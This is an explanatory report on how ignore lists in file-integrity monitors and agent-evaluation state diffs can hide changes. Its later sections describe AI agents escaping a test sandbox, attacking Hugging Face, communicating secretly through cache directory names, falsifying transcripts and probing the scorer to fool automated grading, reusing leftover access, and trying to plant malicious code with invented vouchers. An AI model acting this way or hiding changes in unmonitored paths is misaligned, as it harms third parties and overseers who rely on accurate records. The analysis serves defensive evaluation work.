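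It is hard to tell how much the exclusions contributed, because the criminals also had a trusted channel for delivering the update and tried to switch off Microsoft's built-in antivirus. Several antivirus products detected the ransomware itself. Sophos says its own protection against file encryption works even in excluded folders, though the company has a commercial interest in saying so.

An integrity monitor probably would not have helped much here. In the attack that Sophos analysed, the update waited about 94 minutes before it launched the malicious program. A monitor that scanned once a day would have had about a 6.5% chance of starting a scan in that interval, and an administrator would still have had to read the report in time. The case is more relevant to changes that stay on a machine for longer. An automated service wrote new files to Kaseya's folder and ran them, so a file there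 could take effect without a change anywhere else. Sophos points out the risk of excluding such folders.

### Microsoft's advice for Exchange servers

Exchange is Microsoft's mail server software. If an antivirus program locks or quarantines a log or database file that Exchange needs to modify, the server can fail severely, according to Microsoft's *Running Windows antivirus software on Exchange servers*. So for years Microsoft told administrators to exclude certain folders, processes and file types from scanning.

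Microsoft's *Update on the Exchange Server Antivirus Exclusions* (2023) advised administrators to remove four of these exclusions. Two were for folders, which held temporary files from web applications and components of the web server. The other two were for the PowerShell command shell and the process that runs web applications. The update said that the exclusions were no longer needed and might prevent antivirus programs from detecting web shells and malicious web-server modules, which it called "the most common security issues".

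The team reported that removing the exclusions did not affect performance or stability, which it had confirmed for Microsoft's own antivirus program, Defender, on Exchange Server 2019 with the latest updates. For the 2016 and 2013 versions, it said only that it believed the change was safe, and it told administrators to restore the exclusions if problems arose. The advice shows that Microsoft considered the risk serious enough to act on, but the team published no measurements and did not describe a particular intrusion.

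A May 2024 copy of Microsoft's list still names 22 folders to exclude, most of them for logs, databases, mail queues and temporary files. Microsoft also recommends excluding several file types, including `.log`, `.txt` and `.config`, in case somebody moves the files out of their usual folders. Excluding a file type can exempt files in many directories, and `.config` files often contain settings that programs act on.

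Removing an exclusion may cause more disruption in an integrity monitor than in an antivirus program. An antivirus program that begins to scan a folder of temporary files normally produces no alerts unless it finds something suspicious, but an integrity monitor would start to report the routine creation and deletion of those files. Exchange is more useful as an example of how an exclusion can remain in use after the reason for it has gone. The same can happen in an integrity monitor if, for example, an administrator removes a noisy service but leaves its exclusion in place.

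### The early reports from Tripwire users

Tripwire had revealed at least seven intrusions by early 1994. Kim and Spafford describe at least two in which the intruder had replaced many system programs and libraries. Administrators normally watch such files closely, so these detections provide little evidence about changes in excluded paths.

Break-ins across the Internet rose sharply early that year. Spafford asked on Usenet, a network of online discussion groups, whether intruders had used the method described in a recent security advisory to subvert any site that ran Tripwire. No administrator reported such a case. Kim and Spafford considered six explanations for the small number of reports and did not conclude that Tripwire had stopped every intruder.

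| Possible explanation | Kim and Spafford's view |
|---|---|
| Intruders had become less ambitious or less competent | Inconsistent with continuing reports of attacks |
| Sites with Tripwire did not interest intruders | Implausible, because they included government and military sites |
| Administrators were keeping break-ins secret | Possible, but some would probably have reported them in confidence |
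| Administrators who used Tripwire protected their machines unusually well | Would explain the low number |
| Intruders had altered the machines before the baseline existed | Would leave many administrators unaware of the break-in |
| Intruders had altered files without changing their hashes | Almost impossible |

They thought it most credible that Tripwire's users were a "poor sample" for estimating the number of break-ins. The messages they received suggested that these administrators were competent and even paranoid, so their machines were probably harder to break into than most, even without Tripwire.

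Kim and Spafford did not list excluded paths among the explanations, though an intruder who changed only excluded files would also have gone unreported. This could not have happened where administrators used a one-line configuration that covered the whole file system, as some did. At other sites, Spafford's question could not show whether it had happened, because an administrator could report a subverted machine only after discovering the break-in some other way.

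### Why successful cases rarely become public

The monitor does not report files in excluded paths, so a case can become public only if somebody discovers the intrusion by other means. An investigator must then find the file or some trace of it, though the intruder may have moved or deleted it. The investigator must also find out what the ignore list contained at the time, and somebody must publish the findings.

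If each of these four steps succeeded half the time, independently of the others, only one case in sixteen would become public. The real probabilities are unknown, so this example cannot be used to estimate the number of hidden cases, but it shows why a handful of published cases is weak evidence that the technique is rare.

The cases that do become public are also likely to involve products with the same exclusions on many machines. Eclypsium could learn about Ivanti's exclusions by studying the checker, and Kaseya's requirements applied to all its customers. To find out what a server with its own AIDE rules excluded, an investigator would need a copy of the rules from the time of the break-in. If the administrator had since edited them and kept no old version, the investigator might never learn that the path the intruder used had been excluded.

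Investigators can also make the opposite mistake of concluding that an intruder used an exclusion deliberately when they didn't. Many ordinary programs write to temporary directories, and so does much malware. Since default ignore lists often exclude these directories, an intruder's file can end up in an excluded path by chance. A record that the intruder had looked up the exclusions before choosing where to put the file would be better evidence of intent.

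## How do ignore lists affect measurements of what an AI agent changed?

After a break-in, an investigator may have to work out what the ignore list contained at the time. Somebody who tests an AI agent has an easier job. They can take a snapshot of the environment before the agent starts and another when it finishes, and they can choose in advance which differences to ignore. A state diff is the list of things added, removed or altered between the two snapshots. Evaluators use it to find side effects, which are changes that the task did not call for. (A staged file system, such as the one in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), produces a similar list while it holds the changes back for approval.)

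Watching the agent's commands is less reliable than hashing the files. *Before the First Edit?* (2026) describes a run in which a coding agent wrote some temporary files and then copied one of them over a program's source file. A counter that recognised changes by the form of the command detected the temporary files but missed the copy, although the source file was empty when the agent next read it. Hashing the source file before and after the copy would have shown whether it changed.

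A state diff also contains many uninteresting differences. When an agent runs a project's tests, the tests may fill caches, write temporary files and update timestamps, and background services do the same on their own. If evaluators counted all of these changes, an agent that tested its work carefully would look more destructive than one that tested nothing. Evaluators therefore need an ignore list, for much the same reason Ellen did.

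Some of the noise comes from the measuring software. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026) examines a program that gave a file a new version number even when an agent had only read it. In one task, reads moved a source file from version 2 to 3 and later from 4 to 5, though its hash stayed the same each time. The second of these reads also made the program mark five earlier tool outputs as out of date. Comparing the hashes would remove such false changes without any ignore rule.

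A snapshot that records too little can hide a change as completely as a path exclusion does. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026) documents a session in which the first snapshot recorded that a protected file of user notes existed, but not its contents, hash, size or permissions. At the end, the version-control program Git still listed the file as "untracked", but that status does not depend on the file's contents. Nothing in the session showed the agent touching the notes, but nobody could confirm from the snapshots that they were unchanged.

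### Noise left in and changes left out

The evaluator reads a report of all changes between the two snapshots except those that the ignore list covers. This report can go wrong by including noise or by omitting changes that the agent made. "Noise" here includes routine by-products of the agent's commands, such as a cache that fills up during a test.

Suppose that *D* contains 200 changes, of which 180 are noise and 20 are the agent's own.

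| | Agent's changes | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All changes (*D*) | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Removed by the ignore list | 6 | 176 | 182 |
| Reported (*D* − *I*) | 14 | 4 | 18 |

Recall is the share of the agent's changes that appear in the report, here 14 out of 20, or 70%. Precision is the share of the report's entries that are the agent's changes, here 14 out of 18, or 78%. With no ignore list, recall would be 100% and precision 10%. With the list, the evaluator has 182 fewer entries to read but misses six of the agent's changes.

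An evaluator can work out the report's precision by checking its 18 entries and finding that four are noise. Working out the recall requires some other way of learning that the agent made 20 changes, because the report doesn't include the six missing ones. Ignore lists are therefore likely to grow, since every false alarm is a reason to add a rule, while missed changes normally go unnoticed and so don't prompt anyone to remove one.

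Recall also counts every change equally. It matters little if the six missing changes are all cached pictures, but if one is a scheduled job, a recall of 70% makes the measurement look better than it is.

### Why ignored changes cost the agent nothing

An evaluator may use the state diff to score the agent as well as to describe what it did. Suppose that the agent loses *p* points for every reported change. Let *A* be the agent's changes and *N* the noise, and let vertical bars stand for the number of changes in a set:

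```
penalty = p × ( |A − I| + |N − I| )
```

The agent's changes inside *I* do not appear in this formula, so they do not add to the penalty. In the example, with a penalty of one point per change, the agent loses 18 points. It would lose the same number if it had made no ignored changes, or 600, instead of six. If all 20 of its changes had been in ignored places, it would lose only the four points that come from noise.

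Raising the penalty for each reported change doesn't penalize ignored changes, because they are never reported. A stricter rule that fails the agent for a single reported change misses them for the same reason. Ignored changes could still count against the agent indirectly, for example if they made the task fail or if a separate check found them.

The gap matters more when a developer also trains a model on the scores. The project page for AgentDiff, a benchmark that scores agents by state diff, offers its environment for reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher scores. An agent trained this way might or might not learn to put its changes in ignored places.

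### Ignoring named fields in a database

Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) used this benchmark in *Agent-Diff* to test nine language models on 224 office tasks. The agents worked in replicas of Slack (messaging), Box (file storage), Linear (project management) and Google Calendar. In one task, the agent has to find two copies of a document, delete the misfiled one and tag the other.

Each replica keeps its data in a database, and every run starts with a fresh copy. The benchmark saves the tables before and after the run and lists the rows added, deleted or altered. Each task has assertions, which describe the expected changes, and a list of ignored fields. A field is a table column, such as `updated_at`, which records when a row was last updated.

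Every change must either match an assertion or involve only ignored fields. If the benchmark finds any other change, the agent gets zero for the task. An agent that satisfied all five of a task's assertions but also renamed an unrelated folder would lose all five points.

When the agents had no documentation for the services, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored highest, with 88.1 out of 100, and passed 76% of its runs. Llama 4 Scout scored lowest, with 38.0, and passed 29%. A run can fail because the agent missed part of the task or because it changed something else. The scores combine the two, so they don't show how often the agents caused side effects.

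Agent-Diff's ignored fields resemble an attribute mask more than a path exclusion. If the list contains only `updated_at`, the benchmark still reports new rows, deleted rows and changes to any other field. An agent could then hide little beyond a false update time.

But this protection depends on which fields are on the list, and a language model may have chosen them. Pysklo and colleagues generated the tasks with Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They prompted the models to list fields to ignore, such as timestamps and automatically generated IDs, so that unpredictable values wouldn't cause a correct run to fail. Human reviewers then checked that an agent could carry out each task with the information and permissions it had. In describing this review, the researchers don't mention the ignored fields. If a list included the ID that links an event to its calendar, for example, an agent could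 move the event to another calendar without failing the task.

An ignore rule can also apply to more tasks than the one that needed it. According to the project's *test suite extension guide*, the benchmark adds the fields ignored for a whole suite to each test's own ignore list. A field that is noise in most of the tests might matter in one of them.

The strict scoring gives task writers a reason to ignore too much. If a field changes unpredictably in 10% of runs and nobody has added it to the ignore list, about 10% of otherwise perfect runs will fail.

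Assertions can also hide changes, because they may require only that a field contains certain text. If a task asks for a message giving the time of a meeting, and the assertion checks only for the time, a message with the right time and an unrequested sentence would apparently pass.

Other changes never enter *D* because the state diff covers only the services' databases. It leaves out the container where the agent's commands run, which has its own file system for intermediate files. The omission probably hides little here, since the agents' instructions say that files do not persist between commands. It would matter more in a benchmark where the agent kept the same machine from one task to the next.

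Pysklo and colleagues tested how documentation affected the scores, but they don't report testing a shorter or longer list of ignored fields. The recall of the state diff, meaning the share of actual changes it detects, is therefore unknown.

### Ignoring caches and temporary files in a repository

Coding agents add to the noise in file-integrity monitoring because they run programs that write files. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 7,427 tasks from 115 repositories (directories that hold a project's source code) and tested ten combinations of agent and model on a sample of the tasks. The tasks include writing a function, moving or deleting files, and running or testing existing code.

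Three of the benchmark's eleven measures compare the files with the original repository. A run counts toward File Create if the agent created a file that nobody requested, toward File Update if it modified an existing file without being asked, and toward File Delete if it removed one. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among the ten combinations.

| Tasks | File Create | File Update | File Delete |
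|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 0–10.3% | 0–3.2% | 0–0.5% |
| Managing files | 0–6.5% | 0–21.5% | 3.5–24.0% |
| Running and testing code | 2.5–79.0% | 0–30.0% | 0–3.5% |

These figures depend on what Do and colleagues left out. They filtered execution caches from File Create and File Update and did not count temporary files that the agent removed before it finished. Running code can also alter files that are not code, such as `.txt` files, so they checked by hand whether the agent had intended those changes.

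The cache filter could hide runnable code as well as harmless data. Do and colleagues describe the filter in one sentence and don't list the names or directories that count as caches. The projects are written in Python, which normally caches compiled copies of source files and can load them later. A filter that removed all of Python's caches would therefore remove this compiled code too.

A comparison of two snapshots can't show temporary files that were created and deleted between them, so leaving these files out is hard to avoid. In one run, an agent had to test a function in the boto library. It created a test script, changed two of the library's existing files to get the test to run, and deleted the script. The benchmark allowed the script but flagged the run for the two changed files, which seems right. But a temporary script could also change something outside the repository, which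 the file comparison would not show.

The benchmark has another measure for such changes, called Environment Integrity. A language model reads the run's log and judges whether the agent made unnecessary changes to its environment, such as installing a package. On a sample of 200 runs, this judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators 92.5% of the time. But violations were rare, so a judge that answered "no violation" nearly every time would also agree with the annotators in most cases.

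Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

```
kappa = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)
```

The judge's kappa for Environment Integrity was −0.01, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Do and colleagues attribute the low value to the rarity of violations, which can lower kappa even when a judge is competent. Whatever the cause, the sample gives little evidence that the judge would catch the changes that the file comparison misses.

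The rule about temporary files also means that File Create measures how often agents leave files behind, and they may create files in more runs than the rate shows. When the task is to test a function, the agent may create a separate test script if it needs one. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, left unrequested files behind in 79% of the tasks that involved running or testing code. Another agent could have written the same scripts, deleted them and scored 0%.

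This affects how to read the improvement that Do and colleagues report for CODE-KIT, their set of extra tools and written rules for agents. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, CODE-KIT cut the File Create rate from 6.7% to 0.3% for one agent and from 6.4% to 2.2% for another. One of the rules tells the agent to remove temporary files before it declares the task complete, so better cleanup could explain some of the improvement. Cleanup is unlikely to be the main cause, because the File Create rate rose slightly for both agents when they received the full set of rules without the tools.

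A person inspecting cases by hand can recognise things that a pattern would miss, but intent may be the wrong test for side effects. If an agent runs a program that overwrites a user's notes, the notes are gone whether or not the agent meant to overwrite them. Do and colleagues do not say how many cases they inspected or how many they dismissed. They checked their language-model judges against people but report no similar check of the cache filter or the rule about temporary files.

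### Subtracting a control run

An evaluator can also measure the noise instead of trying to list it in advance. In a control run, the same environment runs from the same snapshot for the same length of time without the agent. If *C* is the set of changes in the control run, the evaluator reports *D* − *C*.

Caper, a system described in *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), uses a version of this. It runs a coding agent's command in a container and shows the effects to a second model, which decides whether to keep them. When the container starts, a short probe records the file accesses that the shell and the tracing software make by themselves. Caper subtracts these from the command's trace by count, so if the probe recorded two reads of a file and the trace shows three, one remains. Caper finds lasting changes to files separately, by comparing the workspace before and after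 the command.

Caper's report also gives how many events it observed, included and omitted. An evaluator could do the same with a state diff. In the earlier example, the report would show 182 ignored changes. The reader still wouldn't know that six of them were the agent's, but an unusually high number might prompt someone to check them.

A control run works best for noise that occurs whether or not the agent is running, but much of the noise in the two benchmarks comes from the agent's own activity. In Agent-Diff, `updated_at` normally changes because an agent has updated the row, so an idle replica would probably show no changes. In the coding benchmark, caches fill up when an agent runs code. The evaluator can make the control run more realistic by having a script do ordinary work, such as running the project's tests, but the script won't run exactly the same programs as the agent.

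Noise also varies from run to run. Suppose a file changes by itself in 30% of runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that it changes during the agent's run but in none of *k* control runs is 0.3 × 0.7ᵏ. This is 21% with one control run, 5% with five, and less than 1% with ten. More control runs therefore remove more noise, but they also lengthen the list of files that the evaluator subtracts, and the agent may have changed some of those files too.

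The agent's change may then be subtracted, depending on the evaluator's method. The evaluator can subtract every change to a file that also changed in the control run, or only changes that left the file with the same contents in both runs.

| Change during the agent's run | Subtract by path | Subtract by path and contents |
|---|---|---|
| A cache file ends up identical in both runs | removed | removed |
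| A log contains different times in the two runs | removed | reported |
| The agent edits a log that also changed in the control run | removed | reported |
| A cache appears only because the agent ran a program | reported | reported |

Subtracting changes by path creates a new set of ignored paths, and anything the agent does within them again adds nothing to the measurement. Comparing file contents avoids most of this problem but brings back the noise from every log with timestamped entries.

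In the earlier example of 200 changes, one control run might reproduce 171 of the 180 noisy changes, and two of the agent's 20 changes might be in files that also changed in the control run. If the evaluator then subtracted by path, the report would contain 18 of the agent's changes and nine noisy ones. Recall would be 90% and precision 67%, compared with 70% and 78% for the ignore list. These numbers are invented, and a control run could easily do worse in an environment where most of the noise comes from the agent's activity.

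If an evaluator only wants to know how many changes an agent makes on average, they can run the environment many times with and without the agent and compare the averages. They don't need to classify any individual change. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that, with enough paired runs, this comparison can detect a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

The number of runs needed can be large. Suppose that the number of changes has a standard deviation of 10 from run to run and that the agent adds two changes on average. The evaluator would need about 200 independent runs with the agent and 200 without it to reduce the standard error of the difference to one change, half the size of the effect. They would then have fair evidence that the agent adds about two changes per run, but they wouldn't be able to tell which changes the agent made.

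## Would an AI agent leave harmful changes in ignored places?

An AI agent could leave a harmful change in an ignored place by accident, because its training had favoured such places, or because it wanted to hide the change. It could happen by accident if an ordinary tool writes a file to a cache or temporary directory and something later uses that file. Training can favour ignored places even if the agent doesn't know that an ignore list exists, as long as it sometimes writes there and scores better when it does. To hide a change deliberately, the agent needs a motive and permission to write to the place, and it must know, or be able to guess, what the monitor skips.

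Two incidents in July 2026 provide evidence about all of these. In both, agents acted far outside their tasks and left things behind that later agents used, though as far as the published accounts show, neither incident involved a path that a file-integrity monitor ignored.

### The incidents of July 2026

The larger incident began during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. OpenAI ran the test with some safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they got out through flaws in Artifactory, an internal service that supplied them with software packages. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August.

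The agents were also supposed to be isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. The three spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

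The agents wrote their messages as directory names in the package service's cache, which required only the permissions for installing packages. Caches are among the places most often put on ignore lists, but nothing suggests that the agents chose this one for that reason. They used it because it was a place they could all reach.

Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway. Many had tasks that may have been impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved.

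The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a smaller incident later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models, which had open internet access and no filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code.

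Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, so they are not 19 independent pieces of evidence. AISI also warns that it cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is outside testing.

### Files left by accident

Coding agents often leave unrequested files behind, as the benchmark by Do and colleagues showed. Nearly all such files are probably harmless.

OpenAI describes a less ordinary case from a training run on 8 May. An agent had to complete a spreadsheet from documents it could not reach. It deliberately tried to get around the restriction on internet access by going through the package service. The attempt failed, but the agent accidentally left a file on the service.

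A leftover file can also become harmful when another agent finds it. OpenAI found cases in training where agents wrote notes into shared services, often as a memory for themselves or to test how the service worked. Other agents found the notes, realised that they were sharing the service, and sometimes began using it to communicate, though the agent that wrote the first note may not have planned this. The main message board of July started in a similar way. One agent created test directories in the cache while looking for a way to cheat on its task, and only hours later realised that it could use directory names to ask other agents for help.

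With these cases, the accidental route has the most evidence, at least for the step of leaving files in caches and shared storage. OpenAI says improvised communication is rare in training and doesn't say how many stray files later caused problems.

### What training could favour

If evaluators penalise only the changes they can see, they will not penalise an agent for changes in ignored places. Whether training then moves the agent's changes into those places depends on how often the agent already writes there.

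Suppose that an agent always leaves one file behind, in an ignored place with probability *x* and otherwise in a watched place, where it costs *p* points. In a simple model of reinforcement learning, each training step changes the log-odds of the ignored place, log(*x* / (1 − *x*)), by this amount on average:

```
change in log-odds = learning rate × p × x × (1 − x)
```

If the agent uses the ignored place half the time, *x*(1 − *x*) is 0.25. If it uses it 1% of the time, the value is about 0.01, so learning starts roughly 25 times more slowly. If it never writes there, it has nothing to learn from. The faster case is plausible because ordinary tools already write to caches and temporary directories.

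A real agent could also avoid the penalty by leaving nothing behind. Training would favor leaving a file in an ignored place over deleting it only if the file is useful, for example because it holds notes that help with a later task. The incentive is therefore strongest for agents that return to the same environment.

OpenAI's report has evidence for part of this mechanism. One agent in training had to change the update time of a post on a local social media site to a particular value, but the site had no function for this. The agent found that its browser ran with administrator rights, altered the system's settings to give itself the same rights, and changed the time. It received a positive reward. In another task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it got access to the original through a flaw in the set-up and copied it. It was rewarded for this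 too. OpenAI found that such probing became more frequent during one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack.

So training can reinforce side effects that the scoring doesn't count. This doesn't show that penalizing visible changes would push the remaining side effects into ignored places. In the social media task, the agent changed files in `/etc`, which monitors normally watch. To test this directly, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, apply the ignore list for only one, and compare complete lists of the files each copy changed. Neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues report such a test.

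### Deliberate concealment

Many agents in the ExploitGym incident wanted to hide what they had done. They had worked out how to calculate the secret values that counted as proof of success, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a value obtained the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified command results. All the examples the investigators saw were small tests.

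OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately receive, but Wijk and colleagues found falsified output in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The two statements may refer to different records. The second finding matters more to a defender, because anyone relying on those transcripts would have read some false lines.

The agents' efforts also show how much concealment depends on knowledge. OpenAI's version of the test had no scorer that read transcripts, so the agents could have submitted the calculated values and passed. A published paper about the test had led them to expect one. Some agents found editable logs inside their own containers, and most of these agents correctly concluded that the logs were not the real record. Even so, agents often edited them, some in the hope that it might still help.

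Some of the agents went beyond guessing and left scripts in their containers to report on the scorer after the agents had submitted their work and stopped running. One script revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer. An agent that investigates how its work will be checked might well look for an ignore list too, though there is no record that any of these agents did.

How far this evidence carries over depends on whom or what the agent is trying to deceive. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, when agents reasoned about altering their transcripts, the aim was always to fool the automated scorer. The agents also often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but they reasoned about deceiving people only rarely and weakly. OpenAI likewise found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers. The evidence therefore applies fairly directly to evaluations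 that use a state diff for scoring, since that is an automated check. It is weaker for a file-integrity monitor on a company's server, whose reports go to an administrator.

AISI's incident is a partial exception. When someone publicly questioned the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It was clearly trying to mislead people, although AISI cannot be certain it knew the people were real.

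Wijk and colleagues could also have missed rarer or subtler deception. They had to delegate much of their reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and they acknowledge that they would have struggled to tell if its analysis was misleading.

An AI agent might therefore use an ignored path deliberately. In tests, at least some models have shown a motive to hide things from automated checks, and using a temporary directory requires no special access. However, there is no known case of an agent looking up a monitor's exclusions and acting on them. A similar lack of evidence makes it hard to prove intent in break-ins by human intruders.

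### Would the change last long enough to matter?

Many agents work in a container that the operator deletes afterwards, along with any files left in its cache or temporary directory. This is a strong reason to expect little harm from most leftover files.

OpenAI's agents ran in such containers, one for each run. The package service ran outside them and stayed up between runs, so the messages in its cache survived. Some agents apparently used the message board to back up their notes, because their containers were sometimes reset without warning. They also created accounts on the service, and during the clean-up on 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had made.

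Regularly clearing temporary files has a similar limit. On 6 July, after an outage, OpenAI replaced the package service with a fresh copy, which erased the messages. The tests restarted on 7 July, and agents had a new message board less than three days after the replacement. The model behind the new board had been in training while the earlier one existed, according to OpenAI, so deleting the files could not undo what it had learned from using them.

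Clearing still helps if it happens before anybody reads the file. It would be most useful between sessions, so that one agent cannot pick up what another left.

A stored file also needs a trigger, such as a start-up file or scheduled job, before it can do anything, and a change to the trigger often appears in a monitored place. This protection is much weaker when another agent reads the file. An agent that looks through a temporary directory at the start of its next session may act on a note it finds there, even if no start-up file or scheduled job has changed.

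On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left in the package service's cache and used it to regain administrator access to the service. The material let them create new credentials whenever they wanted, so they didn't need a hidden program that had stayed running. AISI reports a similar case on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, where one agent left messages telling other agents how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found the instructions and used them.

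In both cases, the later agents had similar goals and were looking for help. An agent with an ordinary task might ignore such a note or never open it. The danger is greater if the agent is instructed to read notes from earlier sessions, as in some memory systems.

### Would something else reveal it?

A file-integrity monitor is rarely the only source of warnings. AISI noticed its incident because its security monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the activity had begun three days earlier, on 25 July.

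OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in at Hugging Face. An internal team saw agents using the message board around 26 May. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a security tool detected an agent scanning the internal network. Staff investigated and traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, but advised that the test did not have to stop. The security tool worked, but the response was inadequate. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

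Most of these alerts came from conspicuous activity, such as network scans, unusual use of credentials and enough traffic to bring down the package service. Leaving a single note in a cache would involve none of these. The network sensors might respond if an agent later used the note to attack another machine, but not before then.

OpenAI now has other models read its agents' reasoning for signs of trouble. It estimates that this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The method seems well suited to catching deliberate concealment, since the agents discussed their deceptions openly in their reasoning. It would be less useful for accidents, because an agent that leaves a file behind without noticing has no reason to mention it. Other agents are not much of a safeguard either. Among all the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that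 considered alerting a human, and none did.

An agent may also have easier ways to reach its goal than hiding a file on a monitored machine. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who investigated the attack and concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". It was exploring what it could do to pass its test, and an unnoticed file alone would not have helped with that. When OpenAI's agents needed storage, they used an account on an outside service, and AISI's agent used GitHub. A local monitor would not have covered either one, whatever its ignore list.

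This objection is persuasive for agents with internet access. It is less persuasive for an agent behind strict network controls, which OpenAI and AISI are both introducing, because the agent may be able to use only local and shared storage. The easiest place to write is then often a temporary directory or a cache, so an agent can write to an ignored place just because it is convenient.

### Which deployments carry more risk

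The risk depends heavily on where the agent works and what remains afterwards.

| Condition | Smaller risk | Larger risk |
|---|---|---|
| Life of the machine | A container deleted after each session | A server or personal computer in use for years |
| Shared storage | None, or read-only | A cache or package service that many agents can write to |
| Notes from earlier sessions | The agent starts without any | The agent reads and follows them |
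| Account | An ordinary account used only by the agent | An administrator's account |
| Task | Solvable with the tools provided | Impossible or misconfigured, with a long time to keep trying |

How long a machine is kept probably matters most for accidental changes, because they accumulate. Suppose one session in 1,000 leaves a file that could do harm, and an agent works on the same server for 20 sessions a day. After a year, or 7,300 sessions, the server would hold about seven such files if nobody removed them. If every session ran in a new container, agents would leave just as many files, but each would last only until its session ended.

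An agent with administrator rights can do more damage because it can change system programs and other users' files. It would also have less need of ignored paths to hide a change, since it could alter the monitor's configuration, or the baseline if that is stored on the same machine. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler advises organisations to consider whether agents need write access to systems that investigators may later rely on, and whether to keep independent logs that nobody can alter.

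Giving an AI agent an ordinary account limits the damage it can do but may put a larger share of its changes in ignored places. On a typical Unix system, such an account can write to its home directory, the temporary directories, and a few caches and spools. The AIDE manual recommends excluding most of these. If an administrator gives an agent an ordinary account and also copies a broad ignore list, the monitor could cover almost nothing the agent is able to change.

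Instructions and safeguards also affect how agents behave. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions that its customers get, which is a good reason not to apply the rates from July directly to everyday use. But the experiments measured attacks on infrastructure, and an agent that never attacks anything will still leave caches, scripts and notes behind when it runs ordinary tools.

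## How can a monitor check logs instead of skipping them?

Logs are among the easier volatile files to check because programs normally change them only by adding text at the end. An administrator can write a content-aware rule, which permits a specified kind of change and reports any other. For a log, the rule would permit new lines but report any change to the old ones. Tripwire could partly do this in the early 1990s, and AIDE has been able to do it since February 2023.

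### Tripwire's two log templates

Besides the log template `L`, Kim and Spafford gave Tripwire a template for growing log files. The only difference is that `L` ignores any change in size, while the growing template ignores increases but reports decreases.

A hash of the whole file changes whenever a program adds a line, so comparing hashes would flag every active log at every scan. Both templates therefore omit hashes, and neither detects when somebody rewrites an old entry at the same length.

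The size check in the growing template is also weak. Suppose a log has 1,000 bytes at the baseline and would have 1,400 at the next scan. Somebody could delete 400 bytes of old entries, and the log would still be no smaller than at the baseline. They could delete more as the baseline gets older. If the log grows by 400 bytes a day, it will reach 2,200 bytes after three days, and somebody could then remove all 1,000 original bytes without triggering a report.

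Later versions of Tripwire kept this design. Linux Journal's *Predefined Tripwire Property Mask Variables* gives the attribute masks for files that change regularly and for files that should only grow:

```
Dynamic   +pinugtd-srlbamcCMSH
Growing   +pinugtdl-srbamcCMSH
```

Tripwire checks the properties after the plus sign and ignores those after the minus sign. The two masks differ only in `l`, the test for growth. Both ignore all four hashes, the capital letters at the end.

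### Hashing only the old part of the log

AIDE's `growing` attribute, introduced in version 0.18, lets AIDE check the hash of a log that has grown. For example, a log might be 1,000 bytes when AIDE records its size and hash in the baseline, and 1,400 bytes at the next scan. AIDE then hashes the first 1,000 bytes and compares the result with the baseline hash. If any of those bytes have changed, the hashes differ and AIDE reports the log. If the hashes match, AIDE accepts the 400 new bytes regardless of their content.

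According to AIDE's manual page, `growing` also ignores increases in file size or disk block count, and timestamps later than those in the baseline. AIDE still reports decreases and earlier timestamps. For example, if an intruder changed the log's modification time to one earlier than the baseline's, the next report would list the change.

The table compares this rule with Tripwire's templates. In each case, the log had 1,000 bytes at the baseline and keeps the same inode.

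| Change since the baseline | Tripwire, log | Tripwire, growing log | AIDE, `growing` with a hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service adds 400 bytes | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Somebody alters byte 500, and the service adds 400 bytes | not reported | not reported | reported |
| Somebody deletes the first 300 bytes, and the service adds 400 | not reported | not reported | reported |
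| Somebody cuts the log to 600 bytes | not reported | reported | reported |
| The service adds 400 bytes, and somebody deletes 100 of them | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Somebody adds a false entry at the end | not reported | not reported | not reported |

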